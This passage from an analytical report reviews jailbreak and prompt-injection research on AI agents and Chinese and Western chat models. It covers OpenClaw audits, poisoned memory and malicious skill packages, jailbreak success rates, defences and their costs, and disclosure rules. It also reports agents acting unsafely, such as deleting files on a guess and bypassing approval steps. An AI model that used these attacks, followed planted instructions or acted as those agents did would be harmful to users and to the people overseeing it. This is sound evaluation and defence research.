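Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 43.6% and Mixtral scored zero. The score helps developers choose a useful model, but it can't distinguish resistance from incompetence, because a weak agent and an easily misled one can both score badly. A better control would replace each attack with a harmless extra instruction that uses an equally simple tool. An agent that follows the harmless instructions but not the harmful ones is resisting, while one that follows neither may be unable to carry them out.

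### What the defences cost

Of these four studies, only Agent Security Bench measured defences in completed tasks. The table uses the researchers' combined version of prompt injection, so its rates without a defence differ slightly from the averages above.

| Defence | Success, instructions in request | Success, instructions in tool result | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 28.0% | 29.5% |
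| Marking where the user's request begins and ends | 79.1% | 25.0% | 22.5% |
| Telling the agent to ignore other instructions | 76.8% | 26.3% | 26.6% |
| Adding a reminder after each tool result | not tested | 28.0% | 28.3% |
| Paraphrasing the request | 56.9% | not tested | 27.7% |
| Rewriting the request to fit the agent's purpose | 44.5% | not tested | 26.4% |

Marking the user's request reduced the number of completed tasks by almost a quarter and barely affected attack success. Rewriting the request worked best, but its effect varied widely between models. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it lowered attack success from 87.8% to 35.8% and task completion from 100% to 95.8%. For GPT-4o-mini, it lowered attack success from 95.8% to 61.3%, but task completion fell from 50% to 29.7%. With rewriting, GPT-4o became slightly more vulnerable and completed fewer tasks.

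The researchers used a language model to look for suspicious plans as a defence against poisoned memory, but it missed 66% of poisoned plans and wrongly flagged 20% of clean ones. Paraphrasing lowered the backdoor's success rate from 42.1% to 29.1%. Task completion was 34.4%, higher than the 29.5% without an attack or defence, perhaps because the planted examples also showed the agents how to plan.

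### OpenClaw in China

Research on agents became more urgent in early 2026 with the spread of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that operates a user's computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. Chinese companies released their own versions, including Tencent's QClaw and Moonshot AI's KimiClaw.

AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, describes three official warnings about the agent OpenClaw. On 5 February, a vulnerability database run by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology reported relatively high security risks in some versions. In mid-March, the national cybersecurity emergency team, CNCERT, warned of malicious plugins, misunderstood requests and prompt injection through web pages. A week later, the Ministry of State Security warned that OpenClaw could spread misinformation, in a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" named after the agent's lobster logo.

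In *A Trajectory-Based Safety Audit of Clawdbot (OpenClaw)*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at ShanghaiTech University and Shanghai AI Laboratory ran 34 tests on a real installation of OpenClaw, using a model from the Chinese company MiniMax. Clawdbot is an earlier name for the agent. They judged its behaviour safe in 58.9% of the tests, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be from 42% to 74%.

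The agent was safe in all the tests of factual reliability and in 57% of those involving jailbreaks or prompt injection. It failed every test with an ambiguous request. An attack success rate would not capture these failures, because the tests involved no attacker. In one test, a user asked the agent to delete large files that were slowing down a folder, without saying which ones were disposable, and the agent guessed instead of asking.

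*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), from Xidian University and the telecommunications company China Unicom, compared OpenClaw with five Chinese versions. It used 205 tests in 13 categories, such as gathering information about a system, stealing passwords and sending data out. Information gathering succeeded more than 65% of the time on average. Many of these actions are also routine for administrators, so they are hard to block without disrupting legitimate work.

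KimiClaw and a version of OpenClaw used the same model, Kimi K2.5, but attempts to spread from one computer to another succeeded 66.7% of the time on KimiClaw and 8.3% on OpenClaw. These percentages are consistent with 8 and 1 successes in 12 tests, a difference unlikely to be due to chance alone. The software around a model can therefore matter a great deal, though the study has too few tests per category to rank the products reliably.

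Attackers can also exploit skills, the add-on packages that extend an agent. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), *SkillJect* hid malicious code in these packages and succeeded 95% of the time across four models, compared with 11% for simple injections. The newsletter also describes *AIR*, a Tianjin University system that detects an agent's failures, repairs the damage and writes rules to prevent a repeat. AIR succeeded more than 90% of the time at each stage, but its practical value also depends on how often it interrupts harmless work.

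### From simulated agents to deployed ones

Simulations can show that a model will follow a planted instruction under certain conditions, but how often that would cause harm in practice depends on the agent's tools, its permissions and the checks around it. This also applies to the United States government's agent-hijacking test of DeepSeek.

Agent Security Bench assumes that the attacker has added a harmful tool to the agent's toolkit. This is plausible if users install unvetted skills, but less so if a company approves every tool. Hu and colleagues let OpenClaw run real commands and search the real web, but had it write proposed emails and other account actions to a file instead of carrying them out. This shows what the agent tried to do, but not whether an email provider would have stopped it. Fudan University's *AutoControl Arena* runs real code for files, databases and tool results,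 and uses a language model for dialogue and other changing content.

A simulated agent can look more or less dangerous than a deployed one, depending on its permissions. Hu and colleagues let their agent run any command within its working folder and did not isolate it from the rest of the computer. OpenClaw's security guidance recommends isolation and a strict list of permitted tools. The study's results therefore apply to permissive installations, which careless users may well have.

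Asking the user to confirm each action could prevent many failures. If users caught 90% of harmful actions, the 27.6% success rate for instructions in tool results would fall to about 2.8%. But users may approve requests out of habit, and a request to confirm a pair of Adidas sneakers would not show that the agent had ignored better ones. *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (2026) counts actions that bypass approval as a risk, so the confirmation step also needs testing.

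Monitoring is similarly hard to judge from a simulation. In the OpenClaw audit, the verdicts of an automatic monitor called AgentDoG matched those of the human reviewers on all 34 tests. This is encouraging, but Shanghai AI Laboratory both developed the monitor and helped conduct the audit, and ten of the tests came from a benchmark released with the monitor. AgentDoG was also given complete records after the agent had finished, whereas in deployment it would have to detect a dangerous deletion before the files were gone.

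Even at a low failure rate, failures accumulate over long use, just as they do over repeated jailbreak attempts. Hu and colleagues calculate that an agent with a 5% chance of an unsafe action on each task has a 92% chance of at least one in 50 independent tasks. A useful field test would record a varied sample of everyday tasks, with and without confirmation and monitoring.

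## Tests of deployed Chinese chat models and the developers' responses

A company that hosts a Chinese chat model, as DeepSeek does through its app, can put filters around it. If the company also publishes the weights, people can download the model and run it without those filters. A jailbreak that works on the downloaded model may fail on the hosted service, so a result for "DeepSeek" is hard to interpret unless the tester specifies which one they attacked.

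### What a hosted filter changes

DeepSeek described this difference in an appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its paper on the reasoning model R1, which also appeared in the journal *Nature*. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. On its hosted service, DeepSeek adds what it calls a risk control system, which can reject a conversation whatever the model would have written. If the model complies with a share *m* of harmful requests and the filter catches a share *c* of those cases, users of the service receive harmful answers to

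*m* × (1 − *c*)

of the requests. With *m* at 40% and *c* at 90%, the hosted service fails 4% of the time, and an unfiltered copy on somebody's own computer fails 40% of the time.

DeepSeek's researchers tested several models with and without jailbreaks. With jailbreaks, the unsafe share of DeepSeek-V3's answers rose from 17.6% to 36.4%, while the share of requests it rejected barely changed, from 8.1% to 8.9%. R1 and OpenAI's o1 rejected far more, 79.8% and 87.3%, which the researchers attributed to risk control. They also reported a 33.8% decrease in safe answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but some of that decrease may be extra rejections, which they counted separately from safe answers.

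The researchers concluded that open-weight models, including DeepSeek's and Alibaba's Qwen, face more severe jailbreak problems because local copies have no risk control system. This warning is useful to anyone who installs one, but it draws attention away from the model's training, which DeepSeek controls for every copy. An 80% rejection rate on jailbreaks doesn't measure how often the same filter rejects harmless requests.

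### DeepSeek's distilled models against GPT

In *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), at Queen's University and the University of Waterloo in Canada, tested five distilled DeepSeek models using their weights rather than through DeepSeek's service. These are Qwen and Llama models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters that DeepSeek trained on the output of the larger R1, so the results don't apply directly to the full R1. The researchers compared them with 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which they tested through an OpenAI interface that added no moderation.

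The harmful requests came from HarmBench, a widely used collection, and a trained classifier judged the answers. HarmBench has 510 requests, but 110 involve images, and the researchers seem to have used 320, judging by many of the percentages. The table shows the attack success rates for the largest DeepSeek model and the newest GPT model.

| Attack | DeepSeek, 32B distilled | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
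| None | 40.0% | 9.7% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 41.2% | 2.6% |
| GCG strings transferred from other models | 39.3% | 22.3% |
| ArtPrompt, which draws words with symbols | 45.0% | 22.4% |
| PAIR | 36.7% | 22.3% |
| TAP, transferred | 52.8% | 57.7% |
| Persuasive rewording | 19.4% | 11.6% |
| Requests written by a model without examples | 34.4% | 12.7% |

The DeepSeek model answered 40% of the harmful requests without a jailbreak. Only transferred TAP raised that rate by more than about five percentage points, and four of the seven attacks lowered it. GPT-4 Turbo refused most plain requests, but transferred TAP raised the share it answered by 48 percentage points. The two models therefore differ mainly in how often they refuse plain requests.

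Wu and colleagues concluded that larger DeepSeek models were easier to attack. White-box GCG succeeded on 33.4% of requests to the smallest model and 55.3% to the largest, but only 35.9% to the second largest, so success did not rise steadily with size. GPT-4 did worse than DeepSeek on requests for copyrighted text. One version of GPT-4 produced it 11% of the time, while every DeepSeek model except the smallest scored zero. Small models may not have memorised the text, in which case the zero reflects a lack of ability rather than safety.

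The paper's figures also need checking. On all five DeepSeek models, the rates for white-box TAP match those for transferred GCG to two decimal places. The rates for transferred GCG and PAIR are identical on each of the two versions of GPT-4. Copying errors are a more likely explanation than coincidence. Such errors wouldn't affect the large gap on plain requests, which is the study's most important result.

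### American government tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has tested several Chinese open-weight models. According to *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI*, a Just Security essay in favour of restrictions, a DeepSeek model never refused CAISI's requests for help with cyberattacks or internet fraud, while comparable American models refused almost all of the same requests. Grading errors are very unlikely to explain such a large difference, but the perfect compliance rate is less certain if the sample was small. A model that complies with all of 20 requests could still have a true compliance rate as low as 86%. If CAISI ran the weights without DeepSeek's hosted filter, the result also doesn't show how well that filter works.

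CAISI is part of a government that regards China as a competitor, and it also examines how closely Chinese models follow the Communist Party's positions. Companies that test models can have commercial interests. Cisco, which tested R1 with researchers at the University of Pennsylvania in January 2025, sells products that protect AI systems. These interests affect which models the testers choose and which comparisons they publish, but they don't make the results false.

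A later government assessment, CAISI (2026), was less one-sided about GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) released in June 2026. CAISI found the model's general abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2 and its hacking abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6. It called the model's safeguards and security mixed. The safeguards blocked some uses but allowed the model, when working as an agent, to help develop exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws).

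The harm from a failed refusal depends on what the model can do. In July 2026, American and British government institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, on 41 tasks that require a model to exploit a software flaw. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that K3 never ran code of its choice, the most serious outcome. The most capable proprietary models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 tasks. According to Lawfare, the joint evaluation placed K3 about six months behind the American frontier. These tests measure ability, and a model that fails them may still agree to help with easier tasks.

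### Comparisons between several countries' models

Comparing a DeepSeek model only with the best American models makes nationality look more important than it is. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) scored 14 models on 670 prompts in each of four languages, including English, with a small OpenAI model as the judge. The table shows some of the safety scores, where 1 is the safest.

| Model | Developer's country | English | All four languages |
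|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | United States | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | United States | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | United States | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-235B | China | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | United States | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Kimi K2 | China | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | United States | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | China | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek R1 | China | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Mistral Large | France | 0.20 | 0.17 |

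The newest American models scored far higher than the rest, but Qwen3 and Kimi K2 scored about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3. DeepSeek's models scored lower, and the French model much lower still. Including the other languages lowered Qwen3's score by seven points and raised those of both DeepSeek models by three. A judge from OpenAI might favour OpenAI's models, although this would not explain Claude's perfect score.

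### Official tests in China

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, runs the most regular official tests. In July 2025, it released risk ratings for 15 open-weight coding models (nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek). It rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. According to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* in ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, CAICT made most of its reported results anonymous. Buyers therefore can't tell which two models it rated high-risk.

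According to AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, when testers asked the models to write code from a description, people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. About 9.5% of the outputs could cause real harm without any changes. The newsletter also reports that the models rejected fewer than 40% of advanced prompt attacks and resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose. CAICT included faulty code and false statements in its risk ratings as well as misuse, so a high rating doesn't necessarily mean that a model is easy to jailbreak.

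CAICT also reported a 200% rise in harmful output when testers used inducement attacks on a Chinese reasoning model from 2025. A 200% rise is a tripling, which could be from 1% to 3% or from 30% to 90%. Without the starting rate and the model's name, other researchers can't check the result or compare it with their own.

The institute did name R1 in a joint test with Ant Group, the Chinese financial technology company. The testers used the full 671-billion-parameter model and found that 6% of its intermediate reasoning involved sensitive categories. A filter that checks only final answers would miss this content. "Sensitive" is also a broader term than "harmful". AI Safety in China reports that, according to CAICT, Chinese evaluations focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones focus more on frontier risks and malicious intentions.

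University researchers seem to have had little part in these tests. CAICT recruits companies with the help of an industry alliance. For the 2026 round, it invites companies to register their models and offers certificates afterwards, so a company that expects a bad result can presumably stay away. A related CAICT report on AI governance had four authors, who came from CAICT, the alliance and two ministries, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. The report does use academic work, citing JailbreakRadar, Chu and colleagues' comparison of 17 attacks.

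CAICT's reports also include a finding by Peking University researchers that a short, harmless question or random characters could make R1 reason endlessly. An attacker could use this to waste a provider's computing power, though it isn't a jailbreak, because the model produces nothing forbidden.

### Fudan University's named comparison

University benchmarks, including JailBench and CSSBench, usually name the models they test. The largest recent example from a mainland university is *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Of its 21 authors, 15 worked at Fudan University, one in Australia and one in the United States, and four listed no institution.

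The researchers applied 30 black-box attacks to each of 100 harmful requests, for 3,000 tests per model. They used the judge from each attack's original paper to determine whether any attack succeeded on a given request, and Qwen3Guard, a guard model from Alibaba, to measure the share of safe answers and refusals.

| Model | Requests that no attack broke | Requests that the three best attacks didn't break | Answers judged safe | Answers labelled as refusals |
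|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6% | 37% | 54.3% | 80.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4% | 35% | 46.4% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2% | 29% | 41.2% | 59.7% |
| Qwen3-VL | 0% | 27% | 33.4% | 42.1% |

Qwen3-VL, the only Chinese model in the table, ranked last on every measure. Qwen3-VL and the judge both come from Alibaba, but the result shows no sign of favouritism. On plain harmful requests, Qwen3-VL had matched GPT-5.2, with 96.7% safe answers on one benchmark and 92.3% on another. Models tested with JailBench also responded more safely to plain requests than to attacks.

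The first column is unreliable because judge errors accumulate over the 30 attacks on each request. If the judge wrongly marked 5% of refusals as compliance, only about 21% of requests (0.95³⁰) would appear unbroken even if the model never complied. The models may therefore be safer than the near-zero figures suggest, and differences of two requests in a hundred are too small to rank them.

Qwen3Guard labelled 80.8% of GPT-5.2's answers as refusals but only 54.3% as safe, so it must have classified at least 26.5% of the answers as both refusals and unsafe. Ma and colleagues explain that a model sometimes refuses and then gives harmful content anyway. It would be surprising if GPT-5.2 did this in more than a quarter of all tests, so people should check a sample of those answers before anyone relies on the safety rates.

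Fixed templates, such as well-known role-play prompts, had limited success on all the models, but multi-turn attacks that adapted to each reply still worked consistently. Fudan's own CodeChameleon, a 2024 attack that hides a request in a programming task, still obtained harmful answers from Qwen3-VL. Under one attack, Grok gave safe answers 97% of the time in English and 3% of the time in Chinese.

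### Doubao's missing results

One version of the Fudan report also covers Doubao 1.8, a language model from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Qwen3Guard classified 31.4% of its answers as safe, a slightly lower share than for Qwen3-VL. The version of 16 January 2026 covers six models and leaves Doubao out of the tables. A passage about Qwen3-VL in that version still refers to "both models" and gives Doubao's 31.43%, so the researchers appear to have removed Doubao after writing the text. Ma and colleagues' project page still listed Doubao in March 2026. The reason for the change is unclear.

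*ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) reports a failure rate below 5% for Doubao 1.8, far lower than in the Fudan tests. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was also below 5%, although nearly 59% of its answers in the Fudan tests were unsafe. Because both models did much better in the ForesightSafety tests, the gap is probably due more to the difficulty of the attacks than to anything specific to Doubao. The ForesightSafety attacks were not trivial, since they raised the failure rates of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick above 30%.

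The six-model version kept ByteDance's image generator, Seedream 4.5, and compared it with Google's Nano Banana Pro. The researchers sent requests to the hosted services, so the results reflect the companies' filters. They reported average worst-case safety rates of 20% for Seedream and 54% for Nano Banana Pro, but these rates count only safe images and ignore refusals. The table shows results for the stronger of the two attacks, with 100 requests in each category.

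| Category | Seedream: refused / harmful image | Nano Banana Pro: refused / harmful image |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 58% / 12% | 2% / 25% |
| Violence and gore | 57% / 19% | 10% / 25% |
| Hate | 11% / 84% | 43% / 33% |

Seedream produced fewer harmful images than Google's Nano Banana Pro in two of the three categories, mainly because it refused more requests, but it failed badly on hate. Ignoring refusals makes a service with a working filter look less safe than it is. If refusals count as safe, the averages are 62% for Seedream and 72% for Nano Banana Pro, a much smaller gap than when refusals are ignored.

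### Concordia AI's monitoring

One-off tests quickly go out of date, and the consultancy Concordia AI has tried to follow models over time with its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which it describes as an effort to evaluate safety independently. In May 2026, AI Safety in China summarised the platform's first-quarter results as showing improving safeguards against misuse but stagnating safety on loss of control, the risk that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Jailbreaking is mainly a misuse risk, so these results are modest evidence of progress against it.

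In August, the newsletter reported that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI had introduced a new version of the platform in July, and a change of method can move an index even if no model changes. Risk can also rise when models become more capable but refuse at the same rate. The two reports are therefore compatible, but combining them into a single trend would require each model's results under both methods.

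### How developers have responded

Developers responding to a reported jailbreak should identify the fault, change the model or its filter, and repeat the attack to show that it now fails more often. The best-known Chinese measures are policies broader than a fix for a single jailbreak.

DeepSeek's paper disclosed weaknesses that many companies would prefer to keep private, including that V3 gave twice as many unsafe answers under attack. But Transformer reported in *The problem with DeepSeek* that the company did not appear to have done any safety testing before releasing V3.2 in late 2025. DeepSeek may have tested the model privately, but users have no results to examine.

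Zhipu made a more substantial change in August 2026, when it held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company did so because it considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) attributes the model's gains to further training on the same base model as GLM-5.2. Zhipu also added safeguards against malicious requests and restricted the most sensitive features to vetted security partners, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

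CAISI had finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 five weeks earlier and found that the model would help develop exploits. Zhipu may have taken this into account, but it justified the delay by the new model's abilities rather than a reported failure of the old one. A company can vet users of its hosted service indefinitely, but once the weights are public, anyone can run the model without the company's filters or train it further to weaken refusals. The company therefore has to find the important faults during the two weeks of testing.

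Moonshot AI has taken a similar approach. In October 2026, AI Safety in China reported that the company had restricted the use of its chatbot, Kimi, for cyber offence. This looks more like a general policy than a fix for one jailbreak. The restriction could still stop many jailbreaks if it depends on what a request means rather than how it is worded. A tester could check this by comparing attack success rates and refusals of legitimate security work before and after the change.

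ByteDance's response has the weakest connection with jailbreaks. The company formed a top-level department for AI data and safety, led by former TikTok executive Wang Yinglei, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026). The department grew out of a data team from 2023, and the work TechNode describes is mostly collecting, generating, cleaning and checking training data. Better data could improve refusals, but TechNode does not link the department to the Fudan results or any other reported attack. The department's high position in the company may matter more than better data if it has the power to delay a release.

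### Telling developers before publication

Security researchers usually tell a software company about a flaw before publishing it, so that the company has time to fix it. No one seems to have counted how often Chinese jailbreak researchers do the same, or compared their practice with that of Western researchers. Such a count should record when the researchers notified the developer, whether the developer replied, and whether the attack still worked when the paper appeared, so it would need more than a sentence from each paper's ethics section.

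Telling a developer about a flaw early helps most when the developer hosts the model. DeepSeek could respond to the Peking University finding by limiting how long R1 reasons on its own servers, which would protect every user of the service at once, but it can't change copies that people have already downloaded. The people who run those copies also need to know about the flaw, so there is reason to publish a warning even when the developer has no fix. Researchers can describe the weakness and the attack's success rate while withholding the exact inputs.

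China's 2021 rules on security vulnerabilities in network products require companies to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. Researchers generally may not publish a flaw before the company has provided a repair. The rules were designed for faults in software and hardware, and would easily cover a bug in DeepSeek's app that exposed users' messages. A jailbreak is harder to classify because the program runs as written and the fault lies in what the model has learned. A jailbreak may also have no definite repair, since blocking one wording often leaves others that work.

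The boundary is less clear for agents. If a web page can make an agent run a damaging command, the flaw resembles an ordinary software vulnerability, and a ministry-run vulnerability database has already issued a warning about OpenClaw. One could reasonably apply the reporting rules to that case and not to a chatbot that writes something forbidden, but this interpretation is not settled law.

eWeek reports that with GLM-5.3, Zhipu launched a disclosure ledger that documents 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. A similar ledger for jailbreaks of Zhipu's own models would let outsiders see which reports led to a change. China's rules for frontier AI don't require regular red-teaming and depend mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and prompt reports to the government, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan explained in an interview summarised by ChinAI.

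## How Chinese and Western defences perform when tested

A jailbreak defence can change the prompt, the way the model generates text, or the model's training, or it can filter the output. University researchers usually test their defences on small open-weight models, while companies build theirs into commercial services. Comparing a Chinese university's method with an American company's product would therefore mix differences between countries with differences between types of institution.

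Five measures help to compare similar defences: the access a defender needs, the success rates of fixed and adaptive attacks, over-refusal, and the computation required. Fixed attacks come from earlier research and are not tailored to the defence, while an adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and tries to get around it. No single measure is enough, because a program that refused every request would stop all attacks with almost no computation.

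### Prompts that protect a model

The simplest defences add text to every request before the model reads it. A developer can write this text by hand, but *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2024), from Peking University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, used a program to search for it.

Prompt adversarial tuning alternates between updating two strings of text. It adjusts one, placed after a harmful request, to make the model more likely to comply, and the other, placed before the request, to make the model more likely to refuse. The defensive string therefore has to work against an attack that is also improving.

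A string that made the model refuse everything would win this contest, so the program also tests it on harmless questions. It looks for the defensive string that minimises

α × (loss on harmless questions) + (1 − α) × (loss on refusals),

where each loss is low when the model is likely to give the desired answer. A larger α preserves more of the model's usefulness but weakens the defence.

The finished string is short, so it adds almost no computation when the model runs. The developer needs a model's weights to create the string but can then use it on other models, including closed ones. Five fixed attacks had an average success rate of 70.8% on Vicuna-7B without the defence and 1.8% with it. On GPT-3.5, a string developed on two Vicuna models lowered the average from 42.2% to 2.6%.

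The effect on usefulness varied. Vicuna's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, barely changed, but GPT-3.5's fell from 64.6 to 60.8. MMLU doesn't measure over-refusal, because few of its questions sound dangerous.

Mo and colleagues also gave attackers the protected model's weights and knowledge of the defence. The average success rate of four attacks then rose from about 2% to 25% on the protected Vicuna, and from 1% to 12% on Llama 2. The defence still helped, but far less than it had against attacks without this access.

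An American method, robust prompt optimisation (RPO) from the University of Illinois, also uses gradients to find protective text. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested it against much stronger adaptive attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). A gradient-based attack succeeded 96% of the time, and one that trained a language model to improve its own attempts succeeded 98% of the time.

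These results don't show that the Chinese defence is better than RPO. The adaptive test of the Chinese defence used existing attack programs, while RPO was tested against attackers with far more computing power. The two defences are so similar that the Chinese one would probably also do much worse under the stronger attacks.

### Changes to how a model writes

In *RAIN* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2023), a model drafts a few words, rates them as harmless (+1) or harmful (−1), then goes back and tries other continuations. The researchers worked at Peking University, Microsoft Research Asia, and universities in Australia and Canada.

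The program explores the continuation with the highest value of

*v* + *c* × *p* × √*N* / (1 + *n*),

where *v* is the average rating of drafts that begin with that continuation, *p* is the probability the model gives it, *n* is how often the program has explored it, and *N* is the total for all the alternatives. The constant *c*, which the researchers set to 2, controls how much the program favours neglected options.

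Suppose the model gives a 60% probability to "Certainly" and 20% to "Sorry". It has explored "Certainly" three times, rating every draft harmful, and "Sorry" once, rating the draft harmless. "Certainly" scores −1 + 2 × 0.6 × 2/4 = −0.4, and "Sorry" scores 1 + 2 × 0.2 × 2/2 = 1.4, so the program explores "Sorry" next. After enough rounds, the model keeps the continuation it has explored most often and moves on to the next few words.

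RAIN needs no training, but it depends on the model's ability to recognise harm. Measured against GPT-4's judgments, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA rated its drafts correctly 52% of the time, little better than guessing, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 was correct 98% of the time. Larger models also gained more protection. The success rate of GCG, the gradient-guided attack, fell from 86% to 72% on the smallest Vicuna model and from 94% to 19% on the largest.

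On a 30-billion-parameter model, RAIN raised the share of harmless answers from 82% to 97% without making the answers less helpful. Its main disadvantage is that it took about four times as long as ordinary generation on large models. Li and colleagues say they do not claim that RAIN withstands adaptive attacks. Their GCG strings targeted the model's ordinary generation, not RAIN's search.

*SafeDecoding* (2024), led from the University of Washington, shifts the model's word probabilities towards those of a copy with extra safety training, but only for the first few words of an answer. These words matter because Wei and colleagues had found that a model rarely refuses once it has started by agreeing to the request. Since the defence intervenes only at the start, it should add much less delay than RAIN.

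In the American researchers' tests, four attacks succeeded 88% to 100% of the time on an unprotected Vicuna model and 0% to 4% with *SafeDecoding*. Mo and colleagues found that it gave similar protection, with an average success rate of 4.2% over five attacks. *TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) later tested it against the same five attack methods on Vicuna-7B and reported much higher success rates that average 27.2%.

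The difference is even larger relative to the undefended model. Without a defence, the five attacks had an average success rate of 70.8% in the Peking University study and 43.6% in the later one. The same defence therefore reduced the average success rate by 94% in the first study and by 38% in the second. The studies used different requests and may also have used different judges and settings.

Results for rival defences can also depend on how carefully researchers implement them. Mo and colleagues reported that each of five attacks succeeded equally often against Vicuna with and without self-reminder, a handwritten safety prompt. Chen and colleagues found that self-reminder lowered the average success rate of the same five attacks from 43.6% to 17.2%.

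### Safety training

Unlike prompts and writing rules, Safe RLHF, from Peking University, changes a model's weights. In ordinary preference training, people make one overall choice between answers, so a very helpful answer can win even if it is somewhat harmful. In Safe RLHF, people judge helpfulness and harm separately, and their judgements are used to train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm.

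Training then maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. To do this, the program scores each answer as

reward − λ × cost

and adjusts λ as it goes. If the model's answers are too harmful on average, λ rises, and if they are safe enough, it falls. Suppose an answer has a reward of 8 and a cost of 3, while a refusal has a reward of 2 and a cost of −2. With λ at 0.5, the answer wins by 6.5 to 3. With λ at 2, the refusal wins by 6 to 2. The developer chooses how much harm to allow and doesn't have to guess the right balance in advance.

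Tsinghua University's STAIR and OpenAI's deliberative alignment both train a model to reason about risk before it answers. STAIR trains the model on reasoning it generates itself, using a search procedure that favours steps leading to safe and useful answers. Deliberative alignment teaches a model the text of safety policies, so it can recall and apply the relevant rule. Both methods need access to the model's weights and substantial computing power during training, and the extra reasoning means each answer takes more computation.

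STAIR is a university method for open models, while deliberative alignment is part of how OpenAI trains its commercial models, so comparing them is not a fair test of the two countries. University researchers can't apply OpenAI's procedure to OpenAI's own models, and they lack a comparable stream of real requests for checking over-refusal.

Reasoning does not necessarily make a model safer. Chen and colleagues ran 15 attacks on both DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1. The average success rate was 49% against R1 and 21% against o1. The researchers suggest that some attacks lead a model to use its reasoning to justify a harmful answer. The gap cannot be attributed to safety training alone, because the researchers had access to R1's weights but used o1 through a commercial interface, which may have filtered some answers.

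### Changes to internal representations

In 2024, American researchers introduced circuit breakers, a defence that changes the vectors a model computes on the way to a harmful answer. A developer gives the same harmful and harmless texts to the original model and a copy in training. Training pushes the copy's vectors away from the original's on harmful texts and keeps them close on harmless ones. If the training works, the copy can no longer produce a coherent harmful answer, however the user words the request.

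The circuit-breaker approach looked promising because it doesn't depend on recognising a particular kind of jailbreak, but it failed against adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues' trained attacking model achieved a 100% success rate against it on HarmBench.

CAVGAN, from Wuhan University, also works on internal representations but uses them to detect attacks. It trains two small networks against each other. One alters the vectors of a harmful request to resemble those of a harmless one, and the other learns to tell them apart. The second network can then identify jailbreaks before the model answers.

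In tests by Chen and colleagues, CAVGAN lowered the average success rate of attacks on Vicuna-7B from 51% to 20%. RePE, an older American method based on representations, lowered it to 34%. CAVGAN's 20% comes from a fixed set of attacks, so it can't be compared with the 100% for circuit breakers. Both methods require access to a model's internal vectors, so outsiders can't add them to a closed commercial model.

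### Guard models and false alarms

A guard model can screen any chat model's inputs and outputs without access to that model's weights. It receives far more harmless requests than harmful ones, so even a low rate of over-refusal can affect many people.

Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 95% of harmful requests but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it would catch 95 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flag 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of the 1,094 flagged requests, about 9%, would be harmful.

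In general, if *r* is the share of requests that are harmful, *t* the share of those that the filter catches, and *f* the share of harmless requests that it flags, then

share of alarms that are correct = *r* × *t* / (*r* × *t* + (1 − *r*) × *f*).

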